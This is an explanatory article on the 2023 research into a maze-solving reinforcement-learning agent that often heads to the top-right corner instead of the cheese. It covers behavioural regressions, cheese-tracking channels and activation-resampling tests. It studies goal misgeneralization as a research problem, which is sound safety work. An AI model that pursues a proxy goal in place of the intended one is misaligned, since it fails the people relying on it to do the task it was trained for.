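# Steering the goals of maze-solving reinforcement learning agents with activation vectors

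## What is the maze agent, and what was it trained to do?

The maze agent is a small neural network that moves a cartoon mouse through simple, computer-generated mazes towards a piece of cheese. It learned to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward when it succeeds, and is repeatedly adjusted to earn more reward. AI safety researchers took an interest in the agent because, when the cheese is somewhere other than where it was during training, the agent often navigates competently to the old location. In 2023 a small team changed where the agent goes by altering numbers inside the network while it ran, without retraining it.

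Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained the agent as one of a series for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Alex Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, proposed and supervised the later project to steer it, and Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer worked on that project with support from SERI MATS, a mentorship programme in AI alignment. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, posted in early March 2023 before the team published any results, Turner invited readers to write down what they expected and promised to share the findings whether or not they were impressive. Asked whether the team could easily steer the agent to a range of places in the maze by editing the network's internal numbers by hand, one reader gave a 75% chance that it was impossible and another gave 7%.

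Turner, Grietzer, Mini, Monte MacDiarmid and David Udell published the main post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, on 11 March. A post on drawing the agent towards the top-right corner followed on 31 March, and one on the statistics of its behaviour on 20 April. TurnTrout (2023) collected the series as *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network*. In October, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) combined the results and added measurements in a paper also titled *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Mrinank Sharma, who drafted most of the paper, and Austin Meek had joined the team by then.

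### Policies, activations and channels

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The maze agent's policy is a network with 3.5 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network takes in a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each available action. The program draws one action from those probabilities, the mouse moves or bumps into a wall, and the network receives a new picture. One run from picture to probabilities is called a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each picture. The 2023 experiments altered activations without changing the weights.

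Most of the network consists of convolutional layers. Each one slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and computes a weighted sum of the numbers under it at each position. The sums form a new grid, with high values wherever the picture resembles the filter's pattern. A layer with many filters produces many of these grids, called channels. Later layers apply their own filters to these channels, so their activations can respond to more complicated things than an edge or a patch of colour.

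Throughout, each channel keeps the layout of the picture, so an activation in the lower left of the grid depends mainly on the lower left of the maze. A person can therefore read a channel as a rough map, which is a large part of why the maze agent is easier to inspect than, say, a language model.

### The maze task

The mazes come from Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games in which a program generates each level afresh, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. The program generates each maze from a number called its seed. It uses Kruskal's algorithm, which in effect starts with every cell walled off and removes a wall only when the cells on either side are not yet connected. The resulting maze has no loops or unreachable areas, so exactly one path connects any two open squares without doubling back, and that path is also the shortest. Later measurements rely on this property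 because it makes the route to any given square unambiguous.

Every maze sits on a 25×25 grid. The mazes range in size from 3×3 to the full grid, and solid wall fills the space around smaller ones. The mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner of the accessible part. The network receives a 64×64 pixel colour image of the whole grid, so each square is about two and a half pixels wide and high. The network can take five actions: up, right, down, left, and doing nothing.

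The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode, and no other reward. Langosco and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.999, which slightly reduces the value of the reward for every step the agent takes to reach it. This mildly encourages short routes. At the start of an episode, cheese 100 steps away has a value of 10 × 0.999^100, or about 9.05.

The maze agent was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains an "actor" and a "critic" together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward lies ahead from the present position. PPO adjusts the weights to make an action more probable in similar situations if it turned out better than the critic estimated, and less probable if it turned out worse. Shifting the action probabilities past a set limit in one round doesn't improve the training objective,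 which keeps learning stable. The maze agent's actor and critic share the convolutional layers and separate only at the end. The work described here concerns the actor, because it chooses the mouse's moves.

### Fifteen networks, and the choice of one

In Procgen's original maze game, the cheese can be on any open square, but Langosco and colleagues restricted where it could appear. According to Mini and colleagues, there were fifteen networks, numbered from n = 1 to n = 15, and network n trained only on mazes with the cheese placed at random on an open square within the top-right n×n squares. Each network trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million timesteps, or 2,000 steps per maze on average. Training each one took roughly 30 hours on a single graphics processor of the time.

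The maze project focused on n = 5, so for the main agent the cheese was always in the 5×5 top-right region. Mini and colleagues chose this network because it misgeneralizes, is large enough to be hard for people to understand, and has an environment that is easy to draw and interpret. These are good reasons to pick a maze network, but they don't explain the choice of n = 5 over nearby values.

A middling value of n still has an advantage. With n = 1 the cheese is always in the same corner, so going to the corner earns exactly as much reward as going to the cheese. A comment under *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* points out that this is no longer true at n = 5. An agent that stopped on reaching the top-right region would usually earn nothing, because it would still have to find the cheese among the open squares. The reward at n = 5 therefore favored learning about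 the cheese as well as the corner. With n = 15, the permitted region covers the whole of many smaller mazes, so moving the cheese is a much weaker test.

### How it misgeneralizes

A trained system can fail in new conditions by getting stuck or moving at random. Langosco and colleagues distinguished this from goal misgeneralization, a term they adopted from Rohin Shah and colleagues. In goal misgeneralization, an agent still acts capably in a changed environment but earns low reward because it appears to optimize a different reward from the one it was trained on. For this to happen, the training environment must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over. It must also contain a proxy that matches the intended goal during training but differs from it later. In the maze, position in the top right is such a proxy for the cheese.

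Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares how probable the agent's path, τ, is under two explanations. The probability p_agent(τ) is averaged over many possible goals, assuming the agent is pursuing one of them, while p_device(τ) is averaged over mechanical rules that map an observation to an action without reference to a goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it gets low reward in the new environment and, on average over its paths there, p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

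Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on artificial paths in a 20×20 grid world. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means more probable), and the method gave a 0.9999 probability that the paths were goal-directed. For paths that wandered randomly until they reached a memorized route, the figures were 72 and 69, and the probability of being goal-directed fell to 0.07. So the definition separates the two kinds of failure, at least when the possible goals are few enough to list. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and for the mazes they relied on watching the agent's behavior.

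An agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner ignored cheese placed elsewhere and went to the corner. As the region where cheese could appear during training grew, agents found displaced cheese more often, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, agents learned to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of to the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The maze agents' reward was correct, since they received it only for reaching cheese, but their training left the goal ambiguous.

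The n = 5 agent is less consistent. It goes to the cheese in some mazes, passes it by and heads for the top-right corner in others, and ends up at neither in a few. To study this choice, the team used the decision square, which is where the path from the start to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. Because a maze has no loops, the two paths never rejoin. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and we can't tell from the agent's route which of the two it was heading for.

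Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had cheese in the familiar 5×5 region. In the remaining 5,239, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. That rate hardly fits the "low reward" in the formal definition of goal misgeneralization, and no single substitute goal explains the agent's behaviour. The term is still fair for episodes in which the agent navigates capably but goes past the cheese, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the agent swapped one goal for another.

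### Inside the network

The network's design follows IMPALA, an earlier reinforcement learning system, but leaves out its memory. The network has three IMPALA blocks in sequence. Each starts with a convolution and a pooling step that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halves the grid's width and height. Each IMPALA block then ends with two residual blocks. A residual block sets negative values to zero, applies a convolution, does both again, and then adds the result to its input. The addition lets information pass through unchanged while the convolutions contribute corrections.

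Each IMPALA block has five convolutions, one at the start and two in each of its two residual blocks, so the three IMPALA blocks have fifteen in total. The three pooling steps shrink the grid from 64×64 to 32×32, then 16×16, then 8×8. After the third block, the network flattens its channels into a single list of numbers and passes them through a fully connected layer, the first layer in which every position can affect every other directly. Two small output layers then produce the action probabilities and the critic's estimate of future reward.

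All the activation edits discussed in the following sections are made at the output of the first residual block in the second IMPALA block, just after the residual addition. Eight of the network's fifteen convolutions come before this point. The layer has 128 channels of 16×16, or 32,768 activations. To make an edit, the researchers pause the forward pass here, change some or all of these activations, and run the remaining layers on the result.

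Each channel at this layer is 16 cells wide and the maze grid is 25 squares wide, so one activation corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares across, and editing it cannot target a single square exactly. Each convolution combines only neighbouring positions, so information has not spread far by this layer. A pixel in the top-left corner of the image can affect only a 5×5 patch of any channel, so any trace of the cheese must be near the cheese's position.

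The network has no memory. It receives one picture at a time, so its action probabilities depend only on the current maze and the positions of the cheese and the mouse. An edit to its activations lasts for one forward pass, so the researchers must repeat it at every step where they want it to have an effect.

### Reading a vector field

To judge an edit, the researchers plot a vector field, which Mini proposed. They place the mouse on each open square in turn, run one forward pass, and draw an arrow that sums up the action probabilities. One pass per square is enough because the network has no memory. Watching the mouse run is a poorer test. The program draws each action at random from the network's probabilities, so two runs in the same maze can differ, and a single run misses the squares that the mouse never visits.

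Each arrow has a horizontal part, P(right) − P(left), and a vertical part, P(up) − P(down). Suppose that on some square the network gives these probabilities:

| Action | Probability |
|---|---|
| Right | 0.60 |
| Left | 0.10 |
| Up | 0.20 |
| Down | 0.05 |
| Do nothing | 0.05 |

The horizontal part is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 and the vertical part is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The arrow therefore points mainly right and slightly up. Its length is about 0.52, where a length of 1 would mean that the network put all its probability on one direction. To show the effect of an edit, the researchers make a second plot with the edit in place and subtract the first plot's arrow from the second's at each square, which leaves no arrow where the edit changed nothing.

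An arrow loses some information. A square has no arrow if left and right each have a probability of 0.5, or if the network is certain to do nothing, although the mouse would behave differently in the two cases. The team's quantitative tests therefore use the action probabilities themselves, often at the decision square.

The plot is still a very good way to see the agent's tendencies. In one maze that Mini and colleagues show, the arrows near the cheese lead to it. Farther away, the arrows follow a path towards the top right but stop before the corner.

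## What decides whether the agent goes to the cheese or to the corner?

The agent is more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese is near the top-right corner and when it is only a few steps from the decision square. Using these two facts about a maze and a third, less certain one, the 2023 team could predict the outcome about four times in five. The team concluded that the agent has several goals and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues. The statistics hold up fairly well, but a claim about goals is much harder to establish from behaviour alone.

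### Predicting the outcome from the maze

Mini and colleagues first watched videos of the agent at decision squares. It seemed to go to the cheese more often when the cheese was nearby, or when the agent or the cheese was near the top-right corner. To test these impressions, they measured the distances between five pairs of landmarks, such as the cheese and the decision square, or the cheese and the maze's top-right square. They measured each distance both in a straight line and in steps along the maze's paths, which gave ten features. The eleventh was the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the full 25×25 grid.

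They then ran logistic regressions on the 5,239 mazes they had kept from the original 10,000. Logistic regression is a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, which here was whether the agent reached the cheese in a single run. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and converts the total, z, into a probability:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

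A negative coefficient means that the agent reaches the cheese less often as that distance grows. The team used ℓ1-regularized regression, which penalizes large coefficients and pushes those of unhelpful features towards zero. They fitted the model to 80% of the mazes and measured its accuracy on the other 20%, then repeated this with different random splits.

Always guessing "cheese" is 71.4% accurate. Six of the eleven features beat that on their own, and all six had negative coefficients. The best were the straight-line distances from the cheese to the 5×5 top-right region (77.5%) and to the top-right square (77.3%). The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese reached 76.1%, and the number of steps between them 75.4%. None of the four distances from the decision square to the corner or its region beat the baseline on its own.

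The team's preferred model uses three features and has an accuracy of 82.4%. Its intercept is 1.355. The third column below gives the predicted chance of reaching the cheese when one distance is a standard deviation above its average and the other two are average. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.)

| Feature | Coefficient | Predicted chance of cheese | Accuracy without this feature |
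|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to top-right square | −1.405 | 0.49 | 75.9% |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 0.69 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 0.70 | 81.7% |

These chances assume that the team standardized the features by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The paper doesn't state the units, but the team must have rescaled the distances from maze squares, and standardizing is the usual way to do that. The team had excluded mazes with cheese in the 5×5 region, so the cheese was always at least five squares from the top-right square. If the coefficient of −1.405 applied to each square, then in every maze the model would have given the agent less than a 1% chance of reaching the cheese.

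On that assumption, when all three distances are average, z = 1.355 and the predicted chance of reaching the cheese is about 0.80. If the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner and nothing else changes, z = 1.355 − 1.405 = −0.05, and the chance drops to about 0.49. Each of the other two distances has a weaker effect, but they usually rise together, and raising both by one standard deviation from average lowers the chance to about 0.57.

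The model is wrong in 17.6% of mazes, compared with 28.6% for always guessing "cheese". More than half of that improvement comes from the cheese's distance to the corner, which alone lowers the error rate to 22.7%. Some of the remaining errors would occur even with a perfect understanding of the network, because the mouse's moves are partly random.

### Do these distances cause the choice?

In the March post, Mini and colleagues show two mazes that clearly show the corner's influence. In one, the mouse takes a four-square detour on its way to the corner to pick up the cheese. In the other, the cheese is closer to the mouse, both in steps and in a straight line, but farther from the corner, and the mouse won't go even two squares out of its way to get it.

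One reader was surprised that the cheese's place in the maze mattered so much, since a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere. But the network also has a fully connected layer with separate weights for each position, so it can learn to respond differently to cheese in different places. Posting as monte m, MacDiarmid answered with plots of how often the agent found the cheese at each offset from the corner. The agent always found the cheese when it was inside the 5×5 region, and in the rest of the maze its success was clearly related to the offset. He noted that the relationship wasn't linear and that the plots were not direct evidence of causation.

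Better evidence of causation comes from mazes that the team edited by hand. *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023), by Grietzer and Turner, reports that when the team added steps between the decision square and the cheese but kept every straight-line distance the same, the agent reliably became less likely to move towards the cheese.

They measured this by the probability of the first move from the decision square, because a longer path gives a randomly acting agent more chances to stray. It might therefore reach distant cheese less often even if its initial preference hadn't changed. They had also changed the cheese's distance from the corner by hand, and they were confident that both distances affect the agent's decision.

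### Distances that rise and fall together

Many of the features overlap. When the cheese is many steps from the decision square, it is usually far away in a straight line too. The two distances have a correlation of 0.886, where 1 is the maximum. When two features carry nearly the same information, a regression can divide their joint effect between them in many ways with almost equal accuracy. It might give one a large negative coefficient and the other a positive one that partly cancels it. Because of this problem, called multicollinearity, the size and even the sign of a single coefficient may be misleading, although the model's predictions can still be good.

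Dan Braun, a reader of the March post, warned the team about this. Peli and Alex responded by computing variance inflation factors, which measure how much overlap between features adds to the uncertainty of a coefficient. The factor for a feature is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variation that the other features account for. A value of 1 means no overlap, and the team treated anything above 4 as a warning.

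In the three-feature model, the cheese's distance to the corner has a factor of only 1.05. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have factors of 4.64 and 4.66, so the other features account for about 78% of the variation in each. When Mini and colleagues put all six individually useful features into one model, the overlap was much worse. The straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the 5×5 region had factors of about 108, because they are almost the same measurement.

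The team also checked whether each coefficient kept the sign it had when its feature was used alone. They fitted the six-feature model on 2,000 random splits of the data, with an accuracy of 84.1%. Only the three features in the table above stayed negative throughout. The number of steps from the cheese to the top-right square, which had a negative coefficient alone, now had one of +1.142. (The October paper prints +0.523 for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The April post has −0.523, and only the negative value fits the statement that this sign never flipped.)

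In a further test on 200 random subsets of the features, the signs of the three chosen features also never flipped, according to the October paper. But Peli and Alex had reported a few flips in the post for the strongest feature, the cheese's straight-line distance to the corner. These flips probably aren't serious, since some subsets would have included both that feature and its near-duplicate, the distance to the 5×5 region.

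The March post had included a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region. The four-feature model was 83.3% accurate on a sample where always guessing "cheese" was right 69.1% of the time. The fourth coefficient was +1.326, so the agent seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. The team had expected the opposite, because a distant decision square is less like the situations where the agent had found cheese during training. Used alone, the feature had a negative coefficient, but it predicted worse than always guessing "cheese".

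Peli and Alex concluded that the positive coefficient was a statistical artefact. Extra features of this kind improved accuracy only when their signs flipped, the improvements weren't additive when several features were combined, and the two could think of no mechanism that explained the effects. They were right not to rely on the coefficient, but a flipped sign doesn't prove that a feature has no influence. Distances of every kind tend to be greater in larger mazes, so when the corner is far away, the cheese often is too. A distant corner could therefore appear to make the agent less likely to reach the cheese, even if it makes the agent more likely to do so when the cheese's own distance is held fixed.

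One reader of the March post suggested that if a long walk to the cheese discourages the agent from going there, a long walk to the corner should also discourage it from going to the corner, which would make it more likely to go to the cheese. The regressions don't rule this out.

### The doubtful third feature

Straight-line distance to the cheese has a small coefficient, but whether it affects the agent's decision is still an interesting question. The training reward shrank slightly with every step the agent took, so an agent that weighed the cheese by its discounted reward would care only about the number of steps needed to reach it. For example, if cheese behind a wall were two squares away in a straight line but twenty steps away through the maze, only the twenty steps should matter. If straight-line distance also affects the decision, the agent is also responding to how near the cheese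 looks.

Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project began. He expected to find it because of shard theory, his preferred account of how trained agents come to have goals. The team members also each recorded their predictions as they worked, which Turner described as a guard against hindsight bias. A successful prediction would therefore have been good evidence for the theory.

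The evidence is mixed. In the main sample, removing straight-line distance from the three-feature model reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and removing the number of steps reduced it by 0.5. Both losses are small, as expected when each feature can largely substitute for the other. When Peli and Alex repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, removing straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy, although their other qualitative results held. Hand-edited mazes support an effect of steps but don't settle the question, because mazes that change only the straight-line distance are harder to make and gave mixed results.

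Peli and Alex therefore had only weak confidence in this feature, and Turner said he would no longer make it a headline result. The October paper is less consistent. Mini and colleagues state in the main text that visual proximity to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it, but in the appendix, which is the better guide, they say they are "more cautious" about this distance than about the number of steps.

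The case against simple discounting doesn't depend on this feature, though. If the agent gave the cheese and the corner each a fixed value, and reduced each value according to the number of steps needed to get there, the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner would not affect its choice. Yet that distance is the best predictor the team found.

### Several goals, or one rule?

Shard theory describes a trained agent as a collection of shards, learned influences on its decisions that are each active in some situations and not in others. In a comment under the March post by Mini and colleagues, Turner claimed, in line with this theory, that one can predict which goals will be active from how closely the present situation resembles those in which the agent was rewarded. He also claimed that goals are built from smaller parts that researchers can manipulate separately, and the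 team considered the network's cheese-tracking channels an example. He thought it more useful to think of an agent as having several context-dependent goals than as optimizing one fixed objective.

During the maze agent's training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 region, and the decision square was almost always there too. So when the agent made a move clearly aimed at the cheese, the cheese was close to both the mouse and the corner. If reward strengthened cheese-seeking under those conditions, the tendency should weaken gradually as the cheese gets farther from either one. Peli and Alex had this impression from the videos, and the regression's negative coefficients are consistent with it.

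Mini and colleagues argue that if features of the maze predict whether the agent goes to the cheese, then context influences which goal it pursues, and it isn't choosing at random. The regression's 82.4% accuracy is good evidence against a random choice, but it can't show how many goals the agent has. The regression is a single rule that combines three distances into one number. An agent that followed this rule, and headed up and right whenever the number was too low, would be just as predictable as an agent with two competing goals.

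The agent could also have a single goal, reaching the cheese, but a poor sense of where the cheese is. Training might have biased the network's estimate of the cheese's location toward the top right, and seeing the cheese elsewhere might only partly correct that bias. The agent would then go to cheese near that corner, where the estimate is roughly right, and miss it more often farther away. This would produce the same broad pattern in the regression.

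Peli and Alex proposed their own alternative explanation, in which the agent has one fixed utility function. It gains value on every turn according to how close it is to the top right, gains a fixed amount for sharing a square with the cheese, discounts the future, and acts as if the episode continues after it reaches the cheese. A detour to the cheese would then reduce its time near the corner. This loss would be small when the cheese is near the corner and would grow with the number of steps, which would account for both of the strong effects. They doubted that this model would match the agent's behaviour in detail, but they thought it deserved a fair test.

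Peli and Alex weakly suspected that the agent's priorities change as it moves through a maze, which would count against it having a fixed utility function. The regression can't test this because it uses only one decision square per maze, but a vector field covers every open square. In one maze from the March post, the agent heads for the corner from a square only three tiles north of the cheese. This suggests that its priorities change, but an agent with fixed priorities might also head for the corner if turning back wasn't worth it.

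Later work on mechanisms hasn't settled the question either. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023) reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer clearly correspond to moving up, right, down or left. These channels direct the agent to the cheese when it is in the 5×5 region and often to the top right when it isn't. One mechanism may serve both destinations, or two goals may share the last stage before an action. *Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024) fits shard theory somewhat better, because all the network's layers carry information about the presence of cheese, but this information affects behaviour only in parts of the maze. Trim and Grayston (2024), who also analysed a network trained on procedurally generated mazes, describe the movement towards the top-right corner as a navigational bias that appears even without an explicit goal.

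In some mazes, including seed 0, the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. The team at first dismissed these cases as exceptions because they had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal. They later corrected this, and in the March post Mini and colleagues say that the agent's goals are richer than a combination of the two.

This also limits what we can learn from the regression. It models only whether the agent reached the cheese, so it doesn't distinguish runs that ended in the corner from runs that ended elsewhere. The 28.6% of runs that missed the cheese include both, and the three features predict when the agent will miss the cheese but not where it will go instead.

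### What does this say about maximizing reward?

Turner used the result to criticize a way of thinking about reinforcement learning that he regarded as common. On that view, training selects the policies that earn the most reward, and inductive biases merely break ties between them. (Inductive biases are the tendencies of a network and its training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others.)

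In another comment under the post by Mini and colleagues, Turner noted that the goal "go to the top-right 5×5" doesn't by itself maximize the training reward. He argued that if reward took strict priority, training should have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese. Since it didn't, he concluded that the agent had learned several goals, some of which don't maximize training reward on their own.

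One reader replied that hardly anyone holds the view Turner refuted, which is that reward comes first and inductive biases only break ties. If that were true, the reader argued, training would nearly always produce a network that memorized its data, and the reader had never really seen anyone predict that. In the reader's view, inductive biases clearly do more than break ties.

Turner's argument also has a gap. An agent could head up and right until it neared the top-right region, and then go to the cheese. In the training mazes, this policy would collect the cheese as reliably as one that looked for cheese everywhere. The two policies would behave differently only in mazes unlike those used in training. A process that selected strictly for training reward could therefore produce an agent that passes distant cheese, since inductive biases would determine which of the two policies the agent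 learned.

Turner is right that the agent must have learned more than going to the top-right region, and that no single simple goal describes its behaviour. This doesn't show that training failed to select for reward. He would describe the combined policy as two shards, while someone else might call it one policy with two stages, and the behavioural statistics fit both descriptions.

A reader of the April post by Peli and Alex suggested that the agent might be too weak for us to learn much from it, and expected a more capable agent to look more like a pure cheese-finder. A member of the team answered that the network already got the cheese in nearly every training episode, and that a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learned to get it every time. The reader then asked about an agent trained with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment. The team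 member said they would be somewhat surprised if such an agent reached the cheese in over 90% of test mazes, and the reader offered to bet at even odds that it would.

They agreed more about the training mazes. The reader proposed keeping 25 possible cheese positions but scattering them at random across the maze. The team member thought this had a good chance of producing an agent closer to one that seeks cheese everywhere.

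## Which parts of the network track the cheese, and how was this tested?

The behavioural statistics couldn't explain how the network makes its choices, so the 2023 team also looked for the parts of it that track the cheese's position. About halfway through the network, they found eleven channels whose positive activations follow the cheese around the maze. When they replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes, the agent's behaviour changed more if the other maze had the cheese in a different place than if it had the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour partly by tracking the cheese's location. The team did not work out how later layers use them.

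### Finding channel 55

The search began with the cheese vector, which is the network's activations for a maze with cheese minus its activations for the same maze without it. Activations that don't respond to the cheese cancel out, leaving nonzero values only where the cheese makes a difference. Grietzer looked through the channels with nonzero values. Mini had built a graphical maze editor, and Turner had built a display of the activations that updated with every edit, so a person could move the cheese and see how the activations changed.

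Mini and colleagues write in the March post that channel 55 had positive values at the cheese, usually around 0.6, and negative values elsewhere, usually around −0.2. A channel can respond to the cheese without affecting the agent's moves, so Grietzer set all of channel 55's activations to zero and compared the vector fields with and without this change in dozens of mazes. The change slightly but reliably weakened the agent's movement towards the cheese, and he noticed no other effect. The effect may have been slight because other channels carry the same information.

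Grietzer and Turner then inspected all 128 channels at this layer and picked out eleven that visibly track the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the network represents the cheese's location redundantly. Grietzer and Turner chose the channels by eye, so the count isn't exact, and someone else might have included a faint twelfth channel or left out a messy one. The two could also easily have missed channels that carry the cheese's location only in combination.

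Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had much less success with the same layer. They treated each position on the 16×16 grid as a point with 128 coordinates, one per channel, and grouped similar points. In the network's first layer, the groups had clearly corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners. At the channel-55 layer, one version of the method put most of the grid in a single group and left every other position in a group of its own. They suggested that the layer might be noisy, more abstract, or missing details the network no longer needed, such as short dead ends.

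Their result is compatible with the finding that eleven channels track the cheese. The grouping uses all 128 channels at once, so the other 117 can obscure a clear signal in those eleven. The result shows that the layer as a whole is hard to interpret, even though some of its channels look simple.

### Why moving the cheese moves the activations

Because a convolutional layer uses the same filter everywhere, the filter's response to an object moves when the object does. Each cell of a channel at this layer covers four pixels of the image's width. If the cheese moves five maze squares left, which is about 13 pixels, the patch of positive activations moves about three cells left. The match is approximate because the cheese can move a pixel or two without leaving its cell.

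Shared filters also explain why these channels work outside the top-right region. The cheese was always in that region during training, so the network was never trained on cheese in the bottom left. But the filters that detect cheese in the top right are also applied to the bottom left. So when the agent walks past distant cheese, it is probably not because this layer failed to detect it.

The map is imprecise, though. Cheese in the middle of the image can affect a 10×10 patch of a channel at this layer, or 100 of its 256 activations. Walls and the mouse can affect patches in the same way. A channel that appears to track only the cheese might therefore also carry information about the rest of the maze, so the team needed to test whether that information affected the agent.

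### Replacing activations with those from another maze

The researchers adapted a method from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for testing claims about what a part of a network does. Each claim implies that some activations can be replaced without changing the network's behaviour. For example, if a part of the network matters only because it carries the cheese's location, replacing its activations with those from another maze with cheese in the same place should make no difference. Researchers test the claim by making the replacement, known as resampling, and checking whether the behaviour changes.

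The team's hypothesis was that the eleven channels affect the agent's actions only by passing on information about where the cheese is in the image. It placed no restriction on the other 117 channels, which could depend on anything in the picture. To test the hypothesis in a given maze, A, they did the following:

1. They generated a second maze, B, with a different layout. In the same-location condition, its cheese was at the same coordinates in the image as in maze A. In the other condition, it could be elsewhere.
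2. They ran the network on maze B and stored the activations of the eleven channels.
3. They ran the network on maze A, paused at the same layer, and overwrote the eleven channels with the stored values. The other 117 channels kept their values from maze A.
4. They let the network finish and compared its action probabilities with the ones it normally gives in maze A.

To produce a vector field, they repeated the last two steps with the mouse on each open square of maze A. They used the same stored values from maze B every time, so the replacement also removed any information the eleven channels carried about the mouse's current position.

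If the hypothesis is right, replacing the activations with those for cheese in the same location shouldn't change the agent's behaviour. Replacing them with those for cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved there. The hypothesis allows the activations in mazes A and B to differ, as long as the differences don't affect what the agent does.

In the October paper's figures, both predictions look about right. After a same-location replacement, the vector field barely changes. The agent goes to the place in maze A that corresponds to the cheese's location in maze B if that location is near the top-right corner, but ignores that place if the location is far from the corner.

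These pictures are only limited evidence that the agent follows the new location. The agent often goes to the top right when it isn't pursuing cheese, so a trip there could mean that it is following the new location or just that it has lost track of the old one. In the paper's further examples, the new location is always in the top-right or bottom-right corner, and when it was in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead. Setting activations by hand is a better test because it lets the team choose the target.

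### How often the agent's choice changed

Mini and colleagues measured how often the replacement changed the agent's most probable action at decision squares in 200 mazes. It did so in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If each maze counts once, that is 80 mazes against 22, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

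The hypothesis can be true even though the 40% is far below 100%. The new location might lie along the same path as the old one, or be so far from the corner that the agent wouldn't go there anyway. The other 117 channels still come from the original maze and might also encode the cheese's true position.

The 11% is more of a problem, because it would be zero if the hypothesis were exactly right. Some of these changes may be trivial, since a tiny shift can swap two actions that are almost equally probable. The measure also misses some large shifts, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 in the probability of the leading action. Mini and colleagues do accept that the channels also have a weak influence through something other than the cheese's location.

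### How much the action probabilities changed

The second measure covers every open square in the first 30 mazes. At each square, it records how much probability the replacement moves between actions. If the probability of going right falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and the probability of going up rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the change is 10%. The paper also describes the measure as an average absolute difference, which would make all the numbers smaller by the same factor. The team averaged the changes, then repeated this with eleven channels picked at random from the other 117.

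| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same location | Cheese in a random location |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Matching the cheese's location didn't reduce the change for the random channels, so the dependence on cheese is not a general property of the layer. This result also counts against another explanation, that mazes with cheese in the same place are alike in other ways that make any replacement between them less disruptive. That similarity should have reduced the change for the random channels too.

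The top row fits the hypothesis less well. The same-location figure should be close to zero, but it is 0.88%, higher than either figure for the random channels. Matching the cheese's location removes only about 30% of the effect of replacing the cheese-tracking channels, compared with about 72% on the decision-square measure. Turner thought the averages were somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true.

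The 30-maze averages are more reliable than results from single mazes, which can look much better. In seed 0, the March post reports an average change of 0.2% for same-location replacements and 1.3% for different-location ones, but Mini and colleagues add that another same-location replacement in that maze gave a higher figure.

### Can the weak result be explained?

The team's one explanation was that they had probably picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's actions. To check, they chose one other channel at random, channel 52, and replaced only its activations. The action probabilities changed by 0.06%, whether the cheese location was the same or different. For channel 55, the changes were 0.18% with the same location and 0.31% with a different one.

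A comparison of two channels is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible because noticeable channels may well have strong activations. It could explain why the cheese-tracking channels have a higher same-location figure than the random ones, but not why that figure is well above zero. Replacing a channel's activations with equivalent ones shouldn't change what the agent does, however much influence the channel has. If 0.88% of the probability moves, the channels must carry something that differs between mazes with the same cheese location and affects the agent's behavior.

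The team also pointed out that the average doesn't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at important squares. A 13×13 maze has about a hundred open squares, so a replacement that completely reversed the agent's choice only at the decision square would produce an average change of about 1%, even though the agent might end up in a different part of the maze. A 1% change at every square would produce the same average, but nobody watching the agent would notice it.

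A reader of the March post made a similar criticism and suggested giving more weight to the squares where the agent spends its time. One can calculate these weights from the action probabilities by treating the agent's movement as a chain of random steps between squares. The decision-square test is a simpler remedy because it covers only a square where the choice matters. The two conditions differ much more clearly there, so the averaged measure probably hid a good part of the effect.

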